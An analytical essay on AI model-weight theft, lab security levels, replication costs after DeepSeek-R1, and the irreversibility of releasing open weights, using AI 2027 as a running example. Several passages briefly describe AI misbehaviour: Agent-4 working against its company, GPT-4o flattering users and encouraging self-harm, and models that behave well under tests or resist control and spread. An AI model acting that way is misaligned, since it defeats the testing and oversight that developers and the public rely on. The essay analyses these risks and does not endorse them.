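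The US government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power into a heavily guarded zone cut off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. In May the government starts requiring security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their positions, as do some who sympathise with AI safety and might become whistleblowers. In August the government wiretaps employees and catches the last Chinese spy.

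By then DeepCent is only two months behind, but it is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. The capability gap may have grown. *AI 2027* assumes that about half of AI progress comes from algorithms, and that in early 2026 AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50%. At that rate, six months produce about seven and a half months of progress at the ordinary pace. By June 2027 AI makes overall progress about five times faster, so two months produce about ten months of ordinary progress.

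The February theft, made possible by weak security, affects the plot most in the autumn, when it makes a dangerous AI harder to deal with. In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and they want to stop using it. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead. If DeepCent had been six months or more behind, OpenBrain could have paused for a while and kept its lead.

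Some readers wondered why China steals only one model when OpenBrain builds two better ones that year. One author later called it a toss-up, reasoning that after the first theft, OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another one harder and slower, and that China was only two or three months behind anyway. A footnote in the story supports this reasoning, since it says a similar theft would now take over three months. By then, DeepCent might have reached the same level unaided. A researcher who had commented on the draft disagreed and guessed that China would have stolen at least part of a later model too, because models may turn out to be smaller or easier to compress than the story assumes. The author was also unsure about sabotage. In the story, the two sides' attacks on each other roughly cancel out, but if attackers had a bigger advantage, both projects might slow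 down a lot.

### RAND's security levels and the forecast behind the story

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines what it would take to protect weights from different kinds of attackers. It warns that if AI improves rapidly, adequate security will require large investments, starting right away. Its five security levels have become the usual way of discussing the problem. A company at a given level can stop the attackers in that row of the table and in the rows above it.

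| Level | Attackers | Budget, up to | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Several weeks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | $1 million | Several months, about 10 people |
| 4 | Intelligence agencies and state-backed groups, in a standard operation | $10 million | A year, about 100 people |
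| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | $1 billion | Several years, about 1,000 people |

States carry out more than 100 level 4 operations every year, so a state could steal model weights from a company at level 3 through fairly routine espionage.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, splits each security level in two, because a company can guard its weights well but its algorithmic secrets badly. A company reaches a level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing a frontier model within two months. For algorithmic secrets, Dean considers the most useful 10 kilobytes, or a few pages of text, of what the company learned in the past month. The company must have a 95% chance of keeping an attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of that text.

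If a company only just meets the standard for weights, an attacker who makes six independent two-month attempts in a row has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of succeeding at least once that year. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a failed one might alert the company or teach the attacker something.

Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 for weights at the end of 2024, partly because about 1,000 employees could work with the weights in their daily research. Google may have been at level 3. Dean expected the leading American company to reach level 3 in 2026, level 4 after the theft in early 2027, and level 5 around the end of that year with extensive government help. China reaches level 5 a few months sooner because it has gathered its project in one place and fears American sabotage.

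Secrets are harder to protect than model weights. Dean concludes that stealing secrets involves about a million times less data, but the figures given, one kilobyte for what a spy needs and two terabytes for a model, make it about two billion times less. Employees can also remember an idea and take it to their next job. Dean expected that a $1 million effort could still steal important secrets from American companies throughout 2026, and that the companies would not reach level 5 for secrets until 2028.

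The spies in the story are based on a similar estimate. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the employees with access to the most valuable secrets are passing them to the other side, rising to 1% in 2026. The starting figure is roughly the share of spies among the top 1,000 people in the Manhattan Project. With 2,000 such employees, a 1% rate means about 20 leaks. If the group were cut to 200 and each person independently had a 1% chance of being compromised, there would still be an 87% chance of at least one leak.

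All these dates are educated guesses. Dean also drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops, who largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most, although they also know more about it.

### The case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for much stricter security in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner thought that American companies were giving away their most important discoveries, and that protecting these was more urgent than protecting model weights because the ideas behind AGI were then being worked out. In Aschenbrenner's view, keeping those ideas secret could be worth as much to the United States as having 10 to 100 times more computing power, while American chip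 controls might make computing about three times as expensive for Chinese companies.

Weights would become critical later, once a model could do AI research by itself. A state that stole such a model could run many copies of it and start its own rapid cycle of improvement. Aschenbrenner also argued that a comfortable lead would help with safety, because the leading country could spend a few months making sure that its models do what people intend. In a close race, nobody could risk stopping. OpenBrain faces the same pressure in *AI 2027*.

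Aschenbrenner's remedy resembles the security around nuclear weapons, with data centres cut off from outside networks, researchers who work in secure rooms and hold clearances, and help from intelligence agencies. He estimated that this would slow research by 10%. A company that accepted the slowdown alone would lose ground to its American competitors, so none of them wants to go first. But the country would be better off if they all did, because it would keep 90% of its speed and its results would no longer be stolen. By this logic, the government has to require the measures.

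The argument rests on the assumption that secrecy would hold back foreign developers for long. Aschenbrenner warned in June 2024 that crucial breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Two and a half years later, Chinese developers are about three months behind the best public American models. A large leak could explain this small gap, but so could distillation or good Chinese research. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports American accusations that six Chinese firms distilled American models. Guarding the weights and the offices would not stop distillation or independent research.

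A lockdown has other drawbacks that are hard to quantify. Measures that keep out spies also make a company harder for outsiders to check. In *AI 2027*, the security clearance requirements remove some of the people most likely to warn the public, and the public learns about Agent-4 only because a whistleblower leaks a memo.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* proposes a less drastic approach, in which intelligence agencies would warn developers about the hackers targeting them and one federal agency would take charge of helping them with security. The article also warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about secret models than American leaders do.

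### Known thefts and attempts

As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of anyone stealing the weights of a leading closed model, though people had stolen or tried to steal other things from AI companies.

The clearest case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had taken thousands of pages of confidential material for China's benefit, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the material concerned AI chip technology and that Ding wanted to use it to build a start-up in China. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the sentence as a day less than a year in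 prison, plus nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding was an insider, the kind of threat that a company at level 3 on RAND's scale should be able to stop.

OpenAI has had two known security incidents. In 2023, someone broke into its internal messaging system and exposed details about the design of its AI systems, according to The Cipher Brief. On September 30, 2026, the company found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room, and prosecutors charged one of its engineers with planting it. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) quotes OpenAI as having "no indications" that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that prosecutors alleged the engineer was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. If so, a scenario in which only China spies on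 American laboratories is too simple.

People can also use a restricted model without stealing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because the model was so good at hacking. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). An employee of an Anthropic contractor seems to have helped them. Anthropic told The Next Web that it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems. The outsiders could use the model until Anthropic shut them out, but they couldn't copy it.

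In February 2026 Google said it had caught people trying to copy its models' abilities through ordinary access. It had not seen the most advanced hacking groups attack frontier models directly, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026). This is weak evidence against the premise that states are eager to steal weights, because the best operations are the hardest to notice, and a company that noticed one might keep quiet. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would class the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. If the law also required companies to report such incidents, the lack of known cases would be stronger evidence.

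The companies act as if they expect spies. Ma reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and that OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. In a filing before it listed its shares, Anthropic said it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter. Government help may be lagging. Former officials told Congress in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

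Anthropic's security chief told VentureBeat in an early interview that protecting the weights got more security resources than anything else at the company. But its ASL-3 standard, which applies to models that could help cause a catastrophe, is only meant to protect weights from most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The target is therefore roughly RAND's level 3, and a company could meet it and still lose its weights the way OpenBrain does.

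People disagree about whether Anthropic meets even that standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google could get Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business and reputation. An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as they knew, the company did meet the standard, including against partners' staff with physical access to the machines. Outsiders can't settle the question, because publishing the details of a company's defences would help attackers.

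### What a thief would gain

How much stolen weights help a state depends first on how much computing power it has. A spy agency might need only a handful of servers to break into a few foreign ministries, but speeding up AI research takes far more. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 and also needs a lot of computing power for experiments. DeepCent can't match that, so it gets much less out of the stolen Agent-2 than OpenBrain did. The premise that theft speeds up research therefore holds mainly for countries that already have large data centres, which excludes North Korea and probably most others.

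A stolen model also goes out of date. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the length of tasks the newest models can handle will roughly triple in the six months after a theft. The thief can keep the stolen model from falling behind as quickly by training it further, as DeepCent does. The Cipher Brief adds that Chinese developers could use a stolen model to train smaller and cheaper ones, which would help them work around their chip shortage.

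The value of stealing a model also depends on how soon an equally good open-weight model becomes available. Suppose a company launches a model *u* months after finishing it, and an open-weight model matches it *L* months after the launch. If a thief has the stolen model running *t* months after the company finishes it, the thief gets a head start of *u* + *L* − *t* months over people who wait for the open model.

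Take *L* as three months, which is about the current lag, and *t* as two.

- If the company launches the model as soon as it is finished, the head start is one month.
- If the company keeps the model to itself for six months first, the head start is seven months.

A one-month head start is little to gain from an operation that could lose a state its best spies and provoke retaliation. China has even less reason to steal weights, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and their developers may have better ones that they haven't released. For hacking ability, the measured lag is four to seven months and the head start on a newly launched model is two to five months, which might be worth having just before a war.

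The theft scenario makes most sense when the leading company has a much better model that it isn't selling, as OpenBrain does. The Cipher Brief considers unreleased models the real target for the same reason. Withholding a dangerous model keeps it away from ordinary criminals but makes it a more attractive target for states, and the value of stealing it grows the longer the company waits to release it.

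Algorithmic secrets can be more useful than weights, depending on who steals them. A country with data centres and good researchers can use a secret to improve every model it trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights help it directly for perhaps a year. A country without data centres and researchers gets nothing from a secret, as happens to Russia in *AI 2027*, but it could run a stolen model on a few rented servers. Aschenbrenner's emphasis on secrets is therefore reasonable for a contest with China, but a writer worried about a smaller state should care more about the weights.

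### One thief or everyone

Theft and leaks lead to very different outcomes, though narratives sometimes treat them as the same security failure. When a state steals a model, two actors have it instead of one. The thief has good reason to guard its copy, since the advantage disappears if everyone has one. The thief also has territory, an economy and an army, so the victim can threaten it or bargain with it. In *AI 2027*, the United States retaliates within weeks, and American diplomats later consider what an arms control treaty might look like.

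If someone publishes stolen weights online, the United States has nobody to bargain with. In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini as a closed service in July 2027. Outside testers have found that a modified version can guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon, and the government believes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The model's safeguards are very hard to get around while it runs on OpenBrain's servers. A leak would remove them, and the danger would then come from whichever of many thousands of people most wanted to do harm.

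People disagree about whether a stolen model is more dangerous in the hands of a state or of criminals and terrorists. In a 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argued that the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security services. The statement was about a trained model, but a secretly stolen one would serve the same purpose. A state with large resources can do more with a model than any gang can in surveillance or war. Terrorists are probably more dangerous when it comes to engineered viruses, because a state would have to fear its own weapon and a small group of terrorists might not.

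One advantage of a leak over a secret theft is that defenders hear about it. Hospitals and banks can download the leaked model, test their own systems with it and quickly fix the flaws they find. After a secret theft, they don't have the model and don't know they need to hurry.

A theft can also lead to a leak. Even the NSA couldn't keep its EternalBlue exploit secret, and once two countries hold the same weights, a spy or a careless employee in either one can leak them. The country that stole the weights might even publish them on purpose, to ruin the developer's business or to ensure that its rival can't use the model against it alone.

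## Cheap replication and what DeepSeek-R1 changed

Stealing a model is less tempting when building an equivalent is cheap. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. The figure of less than $6 million that many people took to be its training cost covered much less than investors assumed, but R1 still changed who can plausibly catch up in a scenario.

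### Why matching an existing model gets cheaper

Reaching a given level of capability costs less each year, partly because chips improve. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI chips' computing power per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew about 1.4-fold a year. Better algorithms have contributed more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts a widely used estimate by Ho and colleagues that training a model to a given level takes about a third as much computation as the year before. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Together, these gains cut the cost about 4.2-fold a year (3 × 1.4).

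Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes a large part of the gain to better data, which developers now filter heavily and often generate with other models, so "algorithms" may be the wrong word for much of it. Distillation can also save a lot of computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the language model BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the computation to train. Followers also learn from published methods, and simply from knowing that something worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, even though little information was public.

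Small developers may gain less than average from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. The gain from switching to transformers was 6.3-fold in a tiny run and 26-fold in one with thirty times as much computation. But these experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the real training runs they were meant to explain, so the effect on real models is uncertain.

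### How long a follower has to wait

Suppose that the first developer spent *C*, a follower can spend *B*, and the cost of reaching the same capability falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*g*^*t*. The follower can afford it once this has dropped to *B*, which gives

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

If the original model cost $100 million, the follower has $1 million, and *g* is 4.2, the wait is ln(100)/ln(4.2), or about 3.2 years. A follower with $10 million would wait half as long.

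Newer estimates of *g* are higher. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computation needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Unlike the older estimates, this one includes the later stages of training, in which models learn to reason.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the research institute MIRI published in December 2025, is closer to what the formula needs. It measures how fast the smallest amount of computation used to reach a given score falls over time, including any help that followers got from distillation. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median was a sixteenfold fall per year and a weighted average was nearly sixtyfold. The author's overall guess for the next year was twentyfold. Critics objected that the results for individual score levels ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, and that developers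 may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks. The author accepted that no single number was reliable but still thought threefold was too low, and one of the main critics agreed.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | *g*, if chips also improve 1.4-fold | Wait with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 4.2 | 3.2 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2–50×) | 14 (2.8–70) | 1.7 years (1.1–4.5) |
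| MIRI | 20× (2–200×) | 28 (2.8–280) | 1.4 years (0.8–4.5) |

A scenario writer who needs one number could use a little under two years and check whether the plot still works at one year and at four.

The formula gives the date when the follower can afford the final training run, but it leaves out the experiments before the run, which cost extra, and the run itself, which may take three months. It also assumes a fixed budget. If the follower's budget doubles every year, the 3.2 years in the first example shrink to 2.2. Finally, the formula covers only training. Reasoning models do much of their computation while answering, so using one can be expensive even if training it was cheap.

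### How leaders can pull ahead anyway

The access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues describe both follow from a simple model. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, which current algorithms turn into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less and every budget buys more performance, so if budgets stay the same, the biggest spender still has the highest performance.

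The leaders' budgets have grown. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023 at up to $100 million, many times that of GPT-3 in 2020. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Chips improve only 1.4-fold a year, so spending on those runs must rise about 3.6-fold a year. With *g* at 14, someone with a fixed $1 million eventually gets every capability, but has to wait about six months longer for each year's frontier model than for the previous year's.

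Leading developers also keep some of their methods secret. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues expected such secrets to spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and people changing jobs. DeepSeek independently worked out how to train a reasoning model, then published the method and the weights.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 and R1

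DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general language model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because its "mixture of experts" design contains many small sub-networks and activates a few at a time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes other savings. The model stores a compressed record of the text it has already read, which saves memory. Much of the arithmetic uses 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Chips also exchange data while they calculate, instead of stopping to wait.

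Most of this built on earlier work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google had used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and that many papers on the technique appeared in 2024.

V3 could not yet reason at length. To teach it, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward for success. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains the steps. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program checks every answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code. Each answer then gets a score:

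score = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Compared with the group, the right answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The software then adjusts the weights to make answers like the right ones more likely, without anyone showing the model how to reason. An older method needs a second model of about the same size to estimate how well each answer is going. DeepSeek did without one by comparing the answers with each other.

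The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, over 10,400 training steps. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. But its answers mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read. DeepSeek made R1 by adding several thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and a final stage that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely more than R1-Zero, so the extra training mostly made the model more pleasant to use and more useful for other tasks.

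### What the $5.6 million covers

The famous figure of $5.576 million is for training V3 and doesn't include R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. Because it is a rental price for the final run, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning a cluster. V3's last training stage used reasoning examples from an early model in the R1 series, and the $10,000 listed for that stage presumably doesn't cover making that model.

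In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that R1's additional training cost about $294,000 at the same hourly rate, which brings the total for both models to about $5.9 million. The experiments probably cost far more. OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final training runs. DeepSeek's ratio isn't public, but at OpenAI's ratio its research computing would have cost nearly $60 million.

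The cost of matching R1 therefore depends on where a follower starts. A company starting from nothing in early 2025 might have needed tens of millions of dollars, while one starting from V3's published weights and DeepSeek's recipe needed a few hundred thousand dollars of computing for the final runs, plus money for staff and some failed attempts.

Copying R1's skills into a smaller model was cheaper still. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on R1's answers and published the results. Epoch AI compares the models' scores on AIME, MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems), and GPQA Diamond (a set of very hard science questions).

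| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model fits on a laptop and comes within five points of R1 on MATH, but it is 22 points behind on GPQA Diamond. A scenario can reasonably have a narrow skill reach home computers soon after it appears in frontier models, but broad expertise should take longer.

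### Did R1 break the cost trend?

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's market value fell by a record $600 billion, and American AI infrastructure stocks lost nearly $1 trillion overall, according to *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies to ever...*. Investors feared that if a small Chinese company could match the best American models for a few million dollars, nobody would need so many expensive chips. But they were comparing the cost of one final training run with other companies' entire budgets. They also overlooked that a leader can use cheaper training to build a better model with the same chips.

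Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply within days. DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* reports that he put the historical fall in training costs at about fourfold a year and judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the best American models of the previous year. A model one year newer and somewhat worse should therefore cost about eight times less, which made V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Amodei considered it new that a Chinese company had got there first.

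The numbers roughly support this. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. If that means $30–50 million, V3 was five to nine times cheaper. Amodei had a commercial interest in the argument, since Anthropic sells closed models, and he was campaigning for tighter chip controls. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) finds that his fourfold trend is close to two other estimates, 2.8-fold and about threefold a year. If the newer estimates of tenfold or more are right, V3 was, if anything, expensive for its date.

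R1 is harder to fit to the trend. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 only four months before R1, and even if costs fall tenfold a year, they would fall only about twofold in that time. The estimate for o1 could easily be wrong, and the first developer of a method rarely finds the cheapest way to use it. Still, DeepSeek's speed in reproducing reasoning was more surprising than what it paid for V3.

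### Which scenario assumptions changed

A scenario written in 2024 could assume that only a company with a frontier budget would get near the frontier. That assumption is no longer safe for the final training run, but it still mostly holds for the full cost of developing a model, because the experiments cost more than the final run. Epoch AI found that even MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers that can learn from the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

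DeepSeek also made it hard to argue that chip controls guarantee a long lead. It trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had weakened for export, and R1 was only about four months behind when it came out. But this doesn't show that computing power stopped mattering. Amodei expected American companies to apply DeepSeek's savings to much larger training runs, which is the performance effect again. A year later Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening, and Epoch AI thought it unlikely to narrow much in the following two or three years.

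DeepSeek-R1 most weakened the assumption that reasoning methods would stay secret. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, yet several companies had their own reasoning models within months. This fits the cycle Cloutier and colleagues describe. A scenario can still give a company a secret method, but if the method stays secret for years, the writer should explain why.

After R1, it was still reasonable to expect the biggest spenders to reach new capabilities first. *DeepSeek-R1* credits much of the model's success to abilities that V3 already had, together with hard questions and a reliable way to check the answers, so R1 didn't show that reinforcement learning can replace a strong starting model. Answers in mathematics and programming contests can be checked reliably, but the quality of writing can't. DeepSeek had also done little reinforcement learning on real software engineering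 because testing each attempt took too long. Capabilities that a program can't easily check may therefore be slower and more expensive to copy.

Followers still need a lot of chips, but the chips may no longer have to be in one place. Kryś and colleagues describe start-ups that trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips spread over several continents and linked by the ordinary internet. In one case the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models performed worse than conventionally trained ones of similar size. If the method improves, groups without a data centre could pool their hardware, but the leaders could use the same techniques across their own data centres.

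### How much distillation explains

Some Americans argue instead that Chinese companies keep up so cheaply by distilling American models, which means training on their answers. By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and in September American agencies made similar charges against six Chinese companies. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. The technique is common, and OpenAI appears to make its own "mini" models that way. The complaint is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service.

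*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies that DeepSeek deliberately added any in the final phase of pretraining. The denial doesn't cover later fine-tuning. However, distillation is a poor explanation for R1-Zero's jump on AIME, because the rewards depended only on whether the final answers were correct and properly formatted. DeepSeek also could not have copied o1's full reasoning, since OpenAI didn't show it.

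The argument over Kimi K3 is also about chips. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of using Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". American rules bar the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive wanted the United States to embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, which does not settle whether the accusations are true. Which chips Moonshot used matters for estimating replication cost, because Kimi K3 is mainly evidence that the export controls can be evaded if it was trained on GB300s, but evidence that Chinese developers have become remarkably efficient if it was trained only on permitted chips.

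Epoch AI has made the best attempt to measure the effect of distillation. It notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Talent and clever algorithms probably don't close such a gap, because the richer companies have those too and can copy published ideas as easily as anyone. Distillation does favour the follower, and Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that it reduces the computation a follower needs several-fold, though probably less than tenfold. It also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But a company that wants a good reasoning model still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

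The waiting-time formula gives a rough check on this. If the computation needed falls tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power waits one year, much longer than the measured lag of four to six months. If distillation cuts the follower's needs fourfold, the remaining gap is 2.5-fold and the wait drops to just under five months. The match is partly luck, because the tenfold trend already includes some distillation and a company's total budget is a poor guide to what it spends on one model. But it suggests distillation could explain a good part of the short lag.

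If so, the lag depends on whether the leaders keep selling access to their best models. If a company keeps its strongest model to itself, competitors can't distil it, and by the same arithmetic the lag would go back up towards a year.

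## Released weights that cannot be recalled, and misaligned models

A company that keeps its strongest model closed can still publish the weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are out. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing open-weight risk. The asymmetry matters most if the model turns out after release to be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers didn't intend.

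The case against publishing a model that might be misaligned has four premises:

- Nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.
- A developer who discovers a defect later can't repair it in every copy.
- Users can remove a model's safeguards.
- Nobody can shut down every running copy.

If released weights cannot be recalled, a developer who publishes a misaligned model gives up the chance to correct it. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released that August. People now download it more than three million times a month. If it had the same fault, OpenAI could only publish a corrected version and ask everyone to switch.

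### What waiting is worth

Delaying an irreversible decision can be worthwhile if new information might arrive in the meantime. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value."

Suppose a developer can publish a model now or test it for another six months. All the figures here are invented. If the model is sound, publishing it now brings benefits worth 100, and a delay would lose 10 of them. If it has a serious hidden defect, publishing it does net harm of 1,000. The extra tests would find the defect 60% of the time, in which case the developer doesn't publish and the result is zero. If *p* is the probability of a defect, the average results are:

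- publish now: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*
- test first, then publish if the tests find nothing: 90(1 − *p*) − 400*p*

| Chance of a hidden defect | Publish now | Test first | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 85 | 0 |
| 5% | 45 | 66 | 0 |
| 20% | −120 | −8 | 0 |

Testing first is better when *p* exceeds about 1.6%. Above about 18%, the developer shouldn't publish even if the tests find nothing. The lower threshold is *c*/(*c* + *dH*), where *c* is the loss from the delay, *d* the chance that the tests find the defect, and *H* the harm the defect would do.

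The case for waiting here is mostly that released weights cannot be recalled. If the developer could withdraw a faulty model quickly and limit the harm to 50, it would take a 25% chance of a defect to justify the delay.

The quality of the tests matters just as much. If they would find only one defect in ten, testing first is never the best choice. The developer should publish at once if *p* is below about 9% and never publish if it is higher. Weak tests are a particularly serious problem for misalignment. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a misaligned model might behave well for the whole six months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous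 but not that it is safe.

A developer might object that waiting prevents less harm if a rival will soon publish an equally dangerous model anyway. But the public would also lose less from the wait, because it could use the rival's model in the meantime, so the threshold might hardly move. The objection is probably popular with developers because they would still lose business by waiting.

### Testing the premises

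Nobody can recall the copies of a released model. Hosting sites can stop offering it, which puts off casual users, but people who already have the weights can go on sharing them. A more promising safeguard is that published models, like stolen ones, go out of date, so defenders would have much better tools against a misaligned model from the year before. However, old models can also become more capable. Casper and colleagues point out that a little extra training and longer reasoning have raised some models well above their advertised abilities, so a developer's tests on release day don't show the most a model will ever be able to do.

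An open-weight model can be repaired after release, but Tse and colleagues note that an update only works where downstream developers choose to install it. Fixing 95% of copies solves most of the problem when the flaw is an ordinary one, such as a bias against some job applicants. But if the model tries to spread and resist control, the remaining 5% could be enough to cause a disaster.

Even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* cites a study in which users did this by accident while fine-tuning a model, and it warns that standard tests often miss the change. So a model could be perfectly aligned at release and still have misaligned fine-tuned versions later, and no amount of testing before release would rule this out. *Open Questions On Open Weights* concludes that nobody can permanently align an open-weight model, because it is outside anyone's central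 control by design.

Whether anyone could shut down every copy of a model depends on its size. Governments could stop a model that needs a data centre more easily than one that runs on laptops, although they would have to cooperate across borders. But a model small enough for a laptop is also less capable.

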